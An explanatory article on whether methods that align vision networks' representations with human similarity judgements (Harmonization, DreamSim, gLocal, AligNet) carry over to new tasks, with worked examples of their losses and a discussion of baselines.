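# Do methods that align neural networks with human behaviour transfer to new tasks?

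## What it means to align a network with people, and what transfer would mean

In computer vision and cognitive science, human alignment is the degree to which a neural network agrees with people, for instance about which two objects are alike or which of two pictures to choose. In AI safety, alignment concerns values and obedience. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, distinguish the alignment of values from the alignment of representations. What follows covers only agreement in representations and choices.

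Over the past few years, researchers have developed alignment methods, which are training steps that use human data to make a network agree more with people. These methods usually succeed on the kind of judgement that supplied the training data, as expected. It is much less clear whether the agreement carries over to tasks for which the method had no human data.

### From a photograph to a list of numbers

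A photograph of a green lizard on a branch enters a network as a grid of pixel values, which pass through many layers of arithmetic controlled by millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining is the long first stage that sets those weights. Developers run a very large, general collection of images through the network and adjust the weights after each batch to improve a score. The score may reflect how often the network gives the right label ("lizard"), or how well it matches pictures to their captions, as in CLIP, a family of networks trained on 400 million to two billion images.

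By the last layers, the network has turned the photograph into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers. This vector is the lizard's representation, and later steps use it instead of the pixels. A single number in it seldom corresponds to anything a person could name, but the distances between vectors are more informative. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found that ViT-B, a widely used image classifier, placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because the images had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

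Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained network on a smaller, more specific dataset, which changes the weights and therefore the lizard's vector. Many alignment methods fine-tune the network on human judgements. Others leave the weights unchanged and learn a transformation of the vectors the network produces. In both cases, the network before alignment is called the base model.

To train a linear probe, the researcher freezes the network's weights, collects the vectors of some labelled photographs and fits a simple linear model to them. To answer "animal or not?", the probe multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds the results and answers "animal" if the total passes a threshold. This draws one flat boundary through the space of vectors, so a probe can succeed only where the representation already makes the distinction easy. Suppose the only two training examples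 are the lizard, labelled as an animal, and a chair, labelled as something else. In the base ViT-B, a fern could well fall on the lizard's side of the boundary and a horse on the chair's. After Muttenthaler and colleagues had aligned the network, lizards lay nearer other animals and further from plants, so one lizard became a better example from which to learn the category. Fine-tuning would be poorly suited to this kind of test because, as Sucholutsky and Griffiths point out, it distorts the representation that the researcher wants to examine.

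### The odd-one-out task and the THINGS data

Aligning a network with people requires a record of what people find similar. Asking them directly is hard because people don't have a ready number for how similar two things are. In the odd-one-out task, a person instead sees three images and picks the one least like the other two, without needing numbers or words. *From fluffy to valuable* (Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, 2020) gives the example of a koala, a doormat and a pretzel. Some people pick the pretzel because the other two are fluffy. Others pick the koala because it is the only living creature, or the doormat because it is inorganic.

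Whether people pair two objects as the most alike of three depends on the third object. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, observe that people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. Varying the third object at random reveals many of the ways two objects can be alike.

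Researchers can give a network the same odd-one-out task by computing the similarity of each pair of vectors. The network's answer is the image left out of the most similar pair. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) attribute the models' choice to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

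Several alignment methods draw on a single collection of human answers. The answers concern objects from THINGS, a database of 1,854 nameable objects with about 26,000 photographs. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues) reports 4.70 million odd-one-out responses from 12,340 people online. These responses cover less than half a per cent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets of objects, and they were collected using only one photograph of each object.

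A sample that thin is enough if people compare objects along a modest number of dimensions. Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, took that gamble with an earlier batch of 1.46 million responses. They derived an embedding, which is again a vector for every object, but one inferred from human answers instead of pixels. Zheng and colleagues had set out the recipe the year before. Every object gets a list of scores, none of them negative and most of them close to zero. The similarity $S_{ij}$ of objects $i$ and $j$ is the sum, over all dimensions, of the product of their scores. The probability that a person pairs $i$ with $j$ and drops $k$ is then

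$$\Pr(\text{drop } k) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

As an invented example, suppose the koala scores 1.5 on "animal-related" and 1 on "fluffy", the doormat scores 1 on "fluffy", the pretzel scores 1.5 on "food-related", and all other scores are zero. The koala and doormat share one dimension, so their similarity is 1, and the other two pairs have similarity 0. The formula gives a 58% chance that a person drops the pretzel and a 21% chance for each of the others, so the model allows for disagreement between people.

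The fitting procedure looks for the scores that make the recorded answers most probable, with a penalty that pushes unneeded scores towards zero. As Riesenhuber (2020), in *How the mind sees the world*, explains, the model began with 90 dimensions, and 49 remained once the researchers had removed those with low weights. People shown the results could label most of the 49 easily and consistently, with names such as "food-related" or "red". In the 2019 version the embedding predicted 63.7% of choices on new triplets. Guessing would give 33%, and people disagree so much among themselves that no model could be expected to pass about 67%. (The full 4.70 million responses later yielded 66 dimensions, some of them finer splits of the old ones, so both numbers turn up in the literature.)

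### Why researchers hoped for more than agreement

People can learn new categories from very few examples. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) asked participants to discover a hidden rule about photographs. Participants found the relevant feature within a few trials, even though no photograph appeared twice. If people learn this quickly because of how they represent objects, a network with similar representations might learn as fast. Sucholutsky and Griffiths imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist watching a modern chemist's experiment. Both know the materials well, but the alchemist divides up the world so differently that he learns little from the demonstration.

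They also express the idea mathematically. A teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "is it closer to A than to B?", and the student's sense of similarity differs from the teacher's on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of these questions. Each answer then carries $1 - H(\varepsilon)$ bits of usable information, where $H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$. At 10% disagreement the student needs nearly twice as many answers as a perfectly matched student, and at 30% more than eight times as many. At 50% the answers are useless, but above 50% they become useful again because a student who is reliably wrong can reverse every answer.

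The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths found one across 491 vision models. The models closest to people and those furthest from them were good at learning from few examples, while those in the middle did worst. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to align networks, but the models differ in much besides their agreement with people. A correlation among them, even one corrected for accuracy on the pretraining data, as theirs was, cannot show what happens when someone aligns a given network. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also complained that many studies simply rely on the intuition that better alignment improves performance.

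Researchers also had a more practical reason for hope, because networks often failed where people did not. The standard example used to be photographs with added noise or blur, but it is now a weak one. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers, and compared vision models with 19 people in a laboratory. On three of the distortions the best model performed about as well as the best person, and on the other three it did far better. Failures like those with the fox, starfish and cat are now a stronger argument for human data, because the network groups the wrong things together even though the images are clear.

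### Three meanings of transfer

If a method raises a network's agreement with people on THINGS triplets, the claim that this gain transfers could refer to any of three results.

One kind of transfer is agreement between the network and people on a new dataset of judgements. The images and the people are new, and the format may be too (for example, rating similarity on a scale or arranging pictures on a screen by similarity), but the people are still judging how similar things are.

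A bolder claim is that the aligned network helps to predict what people choose in a new kind of task. The important case is the learning task, in which people learn a category or a reward rule from feedback after each trial. In choice prediction, researchers build a model on the network's representations, let it learn from the same trials as a participant, and check how well it predicts that participant's choices, including the wrong ones.

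Transfer can also be measured by performance on machine learning tasks, such as classifying birds from one labelled photograph per species. Answers on these tasks are scored on whether they are correct, regardless of what people would have said.

Task accuracy and agreement with people need not rise and fall together. Suppose a participant sorts ten photographs into two boxes, one for metallic objects and one for everything else. She gets seven right and misplaces a grey plastic toy, a gilded picture frame and a glazed vase. A model built on the base network also gets seven right. It misplaces the toy, the frame and one photograph that she sorted correctly. With only two boxes, a shared mistake is an identical answer, so the model matches her on eight photographs out of ten. An alignment method then improves the network, and the new model sorts all ten correctly. Its task accuracy has risen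 from 70% to 100%, but it matches her on only seven photographs because it no longer makes any of her errors.

Li and colleagues found something close to this in their experiment. They measured error consistency, which is 1 when two observers make mistakes on exactly the same images and 0 when their mistakes overlap no more than chance would produce. Between people and models it ranged from 0 to 0.4, the same range that earlier researchers had found for older models. The best models matched or exceeded people in accuracy, but their mistakes were no more like people's than those of older models. This shows that accuracy can improve without agreement improving, but the experiment didn't involve an alignment method, so it doesn't show that alignment causes this.

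Vectors that better predict human similarity judgements can also fail to do better on other tasks. Zheng and colleagues compared their 49-number vectors, built from human choices, with 300-number vectors that other researchers had derived mainly from text. On new triplets, the vectors built from human choices were more accurate (63.7% against 49.3%), but the two tied at 84.6% when predicting which of 23 categories an object belonged to. A 50-number version of the text vectors reached only 71.3% on the category task, so the human data did help a much shorter vector match the accuracy of the full text vectors.

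Demircan and colleagues tested three alignment methods on two learning tasks and found no consistent gain in choice prediction over baselines with the same architecture and pretraining data, but task accuracy rose on average for two of the three methods.

Later evidence is mixed, and much of it concerns other kinds of transfer. AligNet, which Muttenthaler and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, improved agreement with people on new judgement datasets and accuracy on most of the machine learning tasks they tried. Neither result measures how well a model predicts people's choices in a learning task. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) used human odd-one-out choices, with written reasons for them, to train models that handle both images and text. The models then agreed with people more often on new triplets. Their scores rose on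 one general benchmark and fell on another.

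## How four alignment methods change a network

To align a network, researchers need human data, a loss and a decision about which weights may change. The loss is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the desired one, and training adjusts the weights to shrink it. Writing human data into a loss is fairly easy, but it is harder to train on that loss without destroying what the network learned in pretraining, because people have judged or marked a few hundred thousand images at most, while pretraining often uses many millions. Each method described here therefore protects the network's old abilities in some way. With gLocal, the researchers also tried a version with too little protection, and the network became much worse at learning new categories.

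Demircan and colleagues tested Harmonization, DreamSim and gLocal. AligNet, published as a preprint in 2024 and in *Nature* in November 2025, reuses much of gLocal.

### Harmonization and the ClickMe maps

A network can give the same answer, "shovel", whether it relies on the tool's blade or on the garden around it. People rely mostly on the object. When players of a recognition game marked what mattered in photographs, they tended to pick the faces of animals and the working parts of tools. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) tried to make networks depend on the same parts of a picture as people do. They distinguish where the important features are from how an observer combines them into a decision, and the loss in their method, Harmonization, acts only on where the features are.

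The human data come from ClickMe, a game between a person and VGG16, an older image classifier. The person sees a photograph and clicks on the regions that seem important for recognising the object. Those regions appear on a blank canvas, and VGG16 has to categorise the picture as quickly as possible. Pooling many games gives each photograph an importance map, in which a pixel's value is the probability that a person clicked on it. ClickMe has maps for 196,499 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

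These maps are fairly noisy. When Fel and colleagues split the players randomly into two halves, the two average maps had a correlation of 0.66. The machine partner is another possible weakness, since players may have learned to click on whatever helps VGG16. Clicktionary is a similar game with two human players. Fel and colleagues consider its maps more reliable, but those maps cover only 200 photographs.

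To compare a network with people, Fel and colleagues also need a map of the pixels that the network's answer depends on. They use a saliency map, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel's value changed slightly. This map is the gradient $g = \nabla_x f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the image, $\theta$ the weights and $f_\theta(x)$ the output.

Click probabilities and gradients are on different scales, so the two maps are not directly comparable. Fel and colleagues standardise each map by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then set all negative values to zero, which leaves only the regions of above-average importance.

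In an invented example, a photograph of a shovel has only four pixels, showing sky, grass, handle and spade. People click on them with probabilities 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which gives a standardised human map of 0, 0, 0.30 and 1.51. The network's saliencies are 0, 6, 0 and 2, so its answer depends mostly on the grass. Its standardised map is 0, 1.63, 0 and 0, and the distance between the two maps is 2.24. If training swaps the saliencies of grass and spade, the distance falls to 0.33. Multiplying every saliency by ten would not change the distance, so the network can't reduce the loss just by making its gradients larger or smaller.

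On a real photograph, a peak in the network's map might miss the human peak by three pixels, and at full resolution this could count as a complete miss. Fel and colleagues therefore repeat the comparison on a Gaussian pyramid, a series of copies in which each is a blurred and shrunken version of the one before. In the coarser copies, near misses overlap. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| z(\mathcal{P}_i(g))^+ - z(\mathcal{P}_i(\phi))^+ \right\|_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CCE}} + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

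Here $\phi$ is the human map, $\mathcal{P}_i$ produces the $i$-th level of the pyramid, $z$ standardises and the plus sign removes negative values. The middle term, cross-entropy, is the usual loss for classifiers and is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The last term, weight decay, keeps the weights small. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the human maps and the weight decay affect the loss.

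Harmonization takes place during ordinary ImageNet training, not afterwards. All the weights change, and the network can still classify because it is learning to do so at the same time. Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way on the whole ImageNet training set. At most about 15% of those photographs have a ClickMe map, and for the rest the loss has no human term. Fel and colleagues also checked that two of the networks matched their published accuracy when trained by the same recipe without the human term.

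However, each harmonised network needs a full training run. This took about a day for an ImageNet network on specialised chips, but Fel and colleagues did not try to harmonise CLIP because training it is so expensive.

ClickMe contains no judgements about which objects are alike, so even a gain on the odd-one-out task would be a kind of transfer for Harmonization. Fel and colleagues hypothesised that harmonised networks would predict perceptual similarity better, but left testing this to later work.

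### DreamSim and the NIGHTS triplets

The THINGS judgements used one photograph per object, so they don't show how people compare two pictures of the same kind of thing. Older datasets recorded how people judged small distortions such as blur and noise. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) addresses similarity between these two levels, where two pictures share a subject but differ in pose, perspective, colour, shape or the number of items.

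For the NIGHTS dataset (Novel Image Generations with Human-Tested Similarity), the image generator Stable Diffusion produced sets of three pictures, each set from one short prompt that named a category. One picture served as the reference, and participants chose which of the other two was more similar to it. This choice is simpler than the odd-one-out task because the reference is fixed.

Fu and colleagues wanted judgements that are nearly automatic and that everyone shares. They began with 100,000 triplets and collected votes over ten rounds, dropping a triplet as soon as anyone disagreed. They discarded all answers from the participants, about a fifth of the total, who failed at least one check question, in which one of the two options was identical to the reference. The remaining 20,019 triplets had seven unanimous votes each on average, and about 16,000 of them served as training data.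 Participants received less than 5,000 dollars in total for these votes.

The filtering gives clean data, but it also removes every triplet on which people were divided. A network trained on NIGHTS therefore gets no information about how often people disagree or how close a decision was, which could matter for predicting choices.

In *DreamSim*, the distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Call the two options A and B, and their distances from the reference $d_A$ and $d_B$. The training loss is a hinge loss,

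$$\max(0,\; m - \Delta d \cdot y), \qquad \Delta d = d_A - d_B, \qquad m = 0.05$$

where $y$ is $+1$ if people chose B and $-1$ if they chose A. Suppose the network puts A at a distance of 0.30 and B at 0.32, but people chose B. Then $\Delta d$ is $-0.02$ and the loss is $0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07$. Training now moves B closer to the reference and A further away. Once the distances are, say, 0.34 for A and 0.28 for B, $\Delta d$ is 0.06 and the loss is zero.

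The constant $m$ is a margin, here 0.05. A network that ranks the two images correctly by 0.01 still has a loss of 0.04, but a lead of 0.05 or more brings the loss to zero, and the triplet then has no effect on the weights. The hinge loss therefore limits how far any single judgement can push the network, whereas cross-entropy keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the correct answer.

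Fu and colleagues also limited how the weights could change, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Their networks have around a hundred million weights or more, and 16,000 triplets are very little data for adjusting all of them. Most of these weights are in large matrices that multiply the network's vectors. LoRA freezes a matrix $W$, trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and adds their product to $W$. The network then uses $W + BA$ (up to a scaling constant) in place of $W$.

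A matrix $W$ with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 entries. Fu and colleagues chose a rank of 16, so $B$ has 768 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 768 columns. Together, they have 24,576 entries, about 4% as many as $W$. Across the whole network, Fu and colleagues trained about 0.67% as many numbers as the network has parameters. Removing the added matrices restores the base model exactly.

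While the low-rank additions are in place, though, the network can lose old abilities, because the loss doesn't measure them. Having few trainable weights makes large damage less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a low-rank change can move the vector of every image. Fu and colleagues preferred LoRA partly because it agreed with people better than either full fine-tuning or a small trainable network on top of frozen vectors.

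The finished DreamSim metric joins the vectors of three networks end to end: CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open-source version of CLIP) and DINO, which learned from images without labels. Comparing DreamSim with any one of these networks therefore mixes the effect of the human data with the effect of combining three models. *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations* later used NIGHTS to fine-tune several networks, including CLIP, DINO and DINO's successor, DINOv2.

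### gLocal and the THINGS triplets

THINGS triplets are random, so most show three unrelated objects, and people's choices depend mainly on broad categories such as animals, food and tools. Ordinary pretraining does little to arrange these categories. A classifier has to separate tabby cats from raccoons, but its loss is just as low if tabbies end up nearer to raccoons than to other cats. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the arrangement of broad categories while preserving the fine detail, using a method they called gLocal, for global and local.

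gLocal doesn't touch the network's weights. It takes the vector $x$ that the frozen network produces for an image and replaces it with $Wx + b$, where $W$ is a square matrix and $b$ is a vector. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. The similarity of images $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of their new vectors, $S_{ij} = (Wx_i + b)^\top (Wx_j + b)$. A softmax, the formula that Zheng and colleagues applied to scores inferred from human answers, then turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities.

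In the example of the fox, the cat and the starfish, the similarities might be 2 for fox and cat, 1 for cat and starfish, and 0 for fox and starfish. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The starfish is the odd one out with probability 0.67, the fox with 0.24 and the cat with 0.09. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the human answer, so it is 0.41 if the person picked the starfish, 1.41 for the fox and 2.41 for the cat. The global loss is the average of this loss over all the human answers.

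Muttenthaler and colleagues first minimised the global loss with only a standard penalty on the size of $W$, a version they called the naive transform. It agreed with people very well but scrambled the fine structure of the representation. In a CLIP network, only 12.2% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs kept the same nearest neighbour among the others after the transformation. Average accuracy at learning categories from five examples per category fell from 67.7% to 47.6%.

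The reason is probably that the human data contain so little information about fine detail. For that CLIP network, $W$ has almost 590,000 entries, but the human answers cover only 1,854 photographs, each of a different object. No triplet contains two photographs of the same object, and few contain two dogs. The standard penalty also pulls every entry of $W$ towards zero. A direction in the vector space that separates one spaniel from another barely affects the global loss, so training can shrink it almost to nothing.

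One remedy, used by Muttenthaler and colleagues, is a penalty that pulls towards a multiple of the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, instead of towards zero. Scaling all vectors by the same factor keeps every nearest neighbour in place, so under this penalty the original arrangement changes only where that improves the fit to the human data enough to outweigh the penalty. With this change alone, 73.7% of the photographs kept their nearest neighbour.

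They also added a local loss, computed on ImageNet photographs without using their labels. For every photograph, a softmax converts its similarities to all the others into shares that add up to 1. The original vectors give shares $\sigma^*_{ij}$ and the transformed vectors give shares $\sigma^\dagger_{ij}$. With $m$ photographs, the local loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = -\frac{1}{m^2 - m} \sum_{i \neq j} \sigma^*_{ij} \log \sigma^\dagger_{ij}$$

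This is smallest when the transformed shares equal the original ones. Before taking exponentials, the softmax divides the similarities by a constant called the temperature. A low temperature gives the closest images nearly all of the share.

Suppose a photograph of a spaniel has similarities of 0.9 to another spaniel, 0.8 to a terrier and 0.3 to a chair, and the temperature is 0.1. The shares are then 0.730, 0.268 and 0.002. If the transformation lowers the similarity to the chair by 0.2, the photograph's term in the sum rises by about 0.002. Lowering the similarity to the other spaniel by the same amount raises the term by about 0.46. The transformation can therefore move distant images almost freely, as fitting the human data requires, but it has to keep near neighbours close.

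The complete gLocal objective combines all three parts:

$$\min_{W,\,b} \;\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} + \lambda \left\| W - cI \right\|_F^2$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $c$ is the average of the diagonal entries of $W$, and the final term adds up the squared differences between the entries of $W$ and $cI$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the relative weights of the parts.

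With the local loss, 76.3% of photographs kept their nearest neighbour, only slightly more than the 73.7% without it, so the pull towards the identity was mainly responsible for restoring the neighbourhoods. Muttenthaler and colleagues had added the local loss because the strength of the pull was hard to set. In preliminary experiments, a weak pull slightly harmed performance on other tasks, while a very strong one barely changed the representation.

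The gLocal representation resembled the naive one in its ten largest principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. In the remaining 758 components, it was closer to the original.

gLocal's linear transformation doesn't let a linear probe draw any new boundaries. A probe on the new vectors computes $a^\top(Wx + b) + c'$, where $a$ holds the probe's weights and $c'$ is a constant. This equals $(W^\top a)^\top x$ plus another constant, so a probe on the original vectors could draw the same boundary. The transformation can still change which boundary the probe learns from a few examples, because fitting procedures usually penalise large weights, and a distinction that $W$ has stretched needs smaller weights than before. gLocal could therefore help a model learn a category rule sooner, but it can't supply a distinction that the base model lacks. Muttenthaler and colleagues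 suspect that this explains why the method brought little benefit to networks trained only on ImageNet, which may not contain the concepts people use.

### AligNet and its artificial judgements

AligNet gets around both the small number of images in THINGS and the limits of a linear transformation. Muttenthaler and colleagues first aligned a large teacher network with the human data. They then used the teacher to answer millions of new triplets and fine-tuned other networks, the students, on its answers, a process called distillation.

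The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a model similar to CLIP that also learned from pairs of images and text. Muttenthaler and colleagues froze its weights and fitted a linear transformation to its vectors, much as in gLocal. They kept the pull towards the identity but left out the local loss, because the new version did equally well on other tasks without it.

The main change was to replace single human answers with estimated probabilities. The gLocal loss treats each answer as certain. If one person picked the starfish, the loss keeps falling as the probability of the starfish approaches 1, even if many other people would have picked the fox. THINGS usually has only one answer per triplet, so it doesn't directly show how divided people are. Muttenthaler and colleagues estimated this with VICE, a statistical model fitted to the same answers, which describes each object by a set of scores and records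 how uncertain each score is. They drew 50 sets of scores from VICE, computed the triplet probabilities for each set and averaged them.

These averages, $p^*$, became the targets for the teacher's own probabilities, $q$. The loss for a triplet is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} p^* \log \frac{p^*}{q}$$

Suppose VICE estimates that 60% of people would pick the starfish, 30% the fox and 10% the cat, and the teacher gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 as before. The loss is about 0.01, and it would be zero if the teacher gave exactly 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If the recorded person had picked the starfish, the gLocal loss would be 0.41, and lowering it would mean raising the 0.67 further. Soft targets can therefore train a network to spread its probabilities where people differ, although the targets are a model's estimates rather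 than counts of people's choices.

The aligned teacher then labelled triplets of ImageNet photographs. Triplets drawn at random would nearly always show three unrelated things, as they do in THINGS, so Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the photographs into 500 clusters by the teacher's vectors and built each triplet from two photographs in one cluster and one from another. They generated about 10 million triplets and found that using more did not improve results on other tasks. For each triplet, the teacher supplied an odd one out and three probabilities.

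This is only about twice as many answers as people gave for THINGS, but ImageNet has nearly 700 times as many photographs. No person judged the new triplets, so their quality depends on how well the teacher extends human judgements from 1,854 photographs to more than a million.

For fine-tuning, Muttenthaler and colleagues chose students that had learned in different ways, including ImageNet classifiers, DINO, DINOv2 and a network trained to write captions. Each student computes its own three probabilities for a triplet, and the loss measures how far they are from the teacher's:

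$$\min_{\theta^\dagger} \;\; \frac{1}{B} \sum_{s=1}^{B} \text{KL}\!\left( \sigma(S'_s / \tau') \,\big\|\, \sigma(S^\dagger_s / \tau^\dagger) \right) + \lambda \left\| \theta^* - \theta^\dagger \right\|_2^2$$

$B$ is the number of triplets in a batch, $\sigma$ is the softmax, and $S'_s$ and $S^\dagger_s$ are the teacher's and student's three similarities for triplet $s$. The temperatures $\tau'$ and $\tau^\dagger$ are 1 for the teacher and 100 for the student. Student similarities of 200, 100 and 0 therefore give the same probabilities as teacher similarities of 2, 1 and 0. The student has to match the teacher's relative similarities, but its vectors can differ from the teacher's, even in length.

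All the student's weights can change, so the last term protects what they encoded before fine-tuning. Here $\theta^*$ is the weights before fine-tuning and $\theta^\dagger$ is the current weights. Muttenthaler and colleagues call this term weight decay to initialization. If a weight started at 0.8 and is now 0.7, the term adds $0.01\lambda$ to the loss, and moving the weight back to 0.8 would remove that penalty. Ordinary weight decay would add $0.49\lambda$ and pull the weight towards zero. This is the same idea as gLocal's pull towards the identity, but it applies to every weight in the network.

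AligNet fine-tunes every layer, so it can build distinctions that a linear transformation of the final vectors could not. For the ViT-B classifier from the lizard example, Muttenthaler and colleagues report that a linear transformation raised agreement with people on THINGS triplets from 34.9% to 45.5%, whereas AligNet raised it to 60.5%.

However, part of that difference may come from the teacher's own knowledge. The teacher is a strong network that learned from far more data than an ImageNet classifier, and its answers reflect that knowledge as well as the human judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore also trained students on the answers of the unaligned teacher, as a distillation control.

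### Comparing the four methods

The methods draw on different kinds of human behaviour, so there is little reason to expect them to transfer to the same tasks. gLocal and AligNet should be most likely to help when a learning task has a rule about broad categories. DreamSim should be better suited to a rule about pose or layout, and tuning on NIGHTS lowered agreement with people on THINGS.

| Method | Human data | Level of similarity | Weights changed |
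|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonization | Click maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs (ClickMe) | None; the maps mark important regions within one image | All, throughout ImageNet training |
| DreamSim | Unanimous two-way choices on 20,019 triplets of generated images (NIGHTS) | Middle level, such as pose, layout, colour and shape | Small added matrices, about 0.67% of the network's size; original weights frozen |
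| gLocal | 4.70 million odd-one-out answers about 1,854 photographs (THINGS) | Broad categories | None in the network; a matrix and a vector applied to its output |
| AligNet | The same THINGS answers, extended by a teacher to about 10 million ImageNet triplets | Mainly broad categories, with some finer distinctions from the teacher | All of the student's, held close to their starting values |

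## Choosing a baseline that isolates the effect of human data

An aligned network may predict people well for many reasons other than its human data. Suppose a CLIP network aligned with gLocal predicts people's choices better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier. CLIP may be the larger network, and it was trained on far more photographs, with captions instead of category labels. Demircan and colleagues found that larger networks and networks trained on more images both tended to predict people better in their learning tasks, so CLIP might well have outperformed the classifier without gLocal.

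Comparing more networks doesn't isolate the effect of alignment if the better-aligned ones also tend to be larger or trained on more data. Sucholutsky and Griffiths's careful study of 491 vision models still had this problem.

### What a correlation across 491 networks can show

Sucholutsky and Griffiths took their networks from a public library and scored each one for human alignment using more than 425,000 similarity judgements by about 1,200 people. They measured learning from few examples on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They fitted a linear probe to between 1 and 80 photographs per category and tested it on the rest.

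They then picked the five most aligned networks, the five least aligned and the five closest to the average. The U-shape appeared again, although the most aligned networks did better than the least aligned. Some gaps were large, as on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that tend to fool classifiers. When alignment was measured by correlation with people's ratings, the most aligned five scored 59.9% on this set, the least aligned five 30.9% and the average five 10.3%.

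Fifteen networks are not many, so they also looked for the U-shape across all 491. For each network they computed

$$z^2 = \left(\frac{a - \mu}{s}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the network's alignment score, $\mu$ the average score and $s$ the standard deviation. A network two standard deviations above the average gets a 4, and so does one that is two below. An average network gets 0. This number correlated positively with accuracy on CIFAR-100, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths estimate that alignment can predict about 20% of the variance in learning from one example. The correlation was weaker for greyscale pictures of clothes and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures people had judged.

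This test is looser than the one the theory implies. In the theory, the worst student agrees with the teacher on half of the questions, whereas $z^2$ puts the bottom of the curve wherever the average network is.

A bigger difficulty is that networks in the same family tend to have similar alignment and to learn about equally well from few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that almost all MobileNets, small networks designed for phones, had low to medium alignment and learned poorly from few examples. Almost all networks in the NFNet family had high alignment and learned fairly well. All the BEiT models, which learn partly by filling in hidden patches of an image, had very low alignment and learned well. The list of 491 networks contains four BEiT models, so they could make up most of the "least aligned" five. The left arm of the U might then be due mainly to how BEiT models learn,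 and have little to do with their disagreement with people.

Some training decisions also seem to raise both alignment and few-shot accuracy. Sucholutsky and Griffiths name pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet and distillation from another network. Either could produce a correlation between the two measures even if neither measure affected the other. Correcting for ImageNet accuracy removes only the part of the difference that shows up in that accuracy. Two networks can classify ImageNet equally well even if one has seen many more photographs of other things.

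Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that raising alignment can damage performance when it moves a network into the middle range, and suggest that it may be better to avoid alignment altogether where high alignment is impractical. This advice depends on the curve being causal, but nobody moved a single network along it. To find out whether a BEiT model would get worse and then better, someone would have to align one in steps and test it after each step.

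### A ladder of baselines

Researchers can compare an aligned network with various baselines, and they can rank these baselines by how much each has in common with the aligned network.

The weakest baseline is a network with the same architecture as the aligned one. It rules out layer layout and network size as explanations, but these may matter least for similarity judgements. *Human alignment of neural network representations*, an earlier paper led by Muttenthaler, found that architecture and scale had essentially no effect on agreement with people in the odd-one-out task, whereas the training data and the objective did. Muttenthaler and colleagues' AligNet experiments support this. Before any alignment, five networks with the same ViT-B architecture but different pretraining ranged from 34.9% to 51.2% in their agreement with people on THINGS triplets.

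They also compared networks that had the same architecture and about the same number of training images, from either ImageNet or Ecoset, a dataset meant to resemble what people see in daily life. On triplets with two photographs from one category and one from another, ResNet-50's choices matched people's 91.9% of the time after training on ImageNet and 63.9% after training on Ecoset. The test photographs came from ImageNet, which probably helped the version trained on it, but AlexNet, an older network, did better with Ecoset. If the ImageNet version of ResNet-50 had also been through an alignment method, a careless reader could have attributed the 28-point difference to the human data.

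A stricter choice is a matched baseline, which has the same architecture and pretraining data as the aligned model. Better pretraining images then cannot explain a gain, but a different pretraining objective still could. The ViT-B classifier and DINO share an architecture and both learned from ImageNet, but only the classifier used labels. The classifier scored 34.9% on THINGS and DINO scored 46.8%. The safest matched baseline is therefore the base model itself, with the weights it had before alignment.

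An alignment method usually does more than add human data. The network trains for longer, with a new loss, perhaps on new pictures and perhaps with a strong teacher. A stricter control keeps all of this the same but replaces the human judgements with answers from a model that wasn't trained on them. AligNet's distillation control does this by using the unaligned SigLIP as the teacher. For DreamSim, an ordinary network could replace people in judging which of the two pictures in each NIGHTS triplet is more like the reference. If the aligned network still does better than the control, extra training, new pictures and the teacher's general knowledge can't fully explain the improvement.

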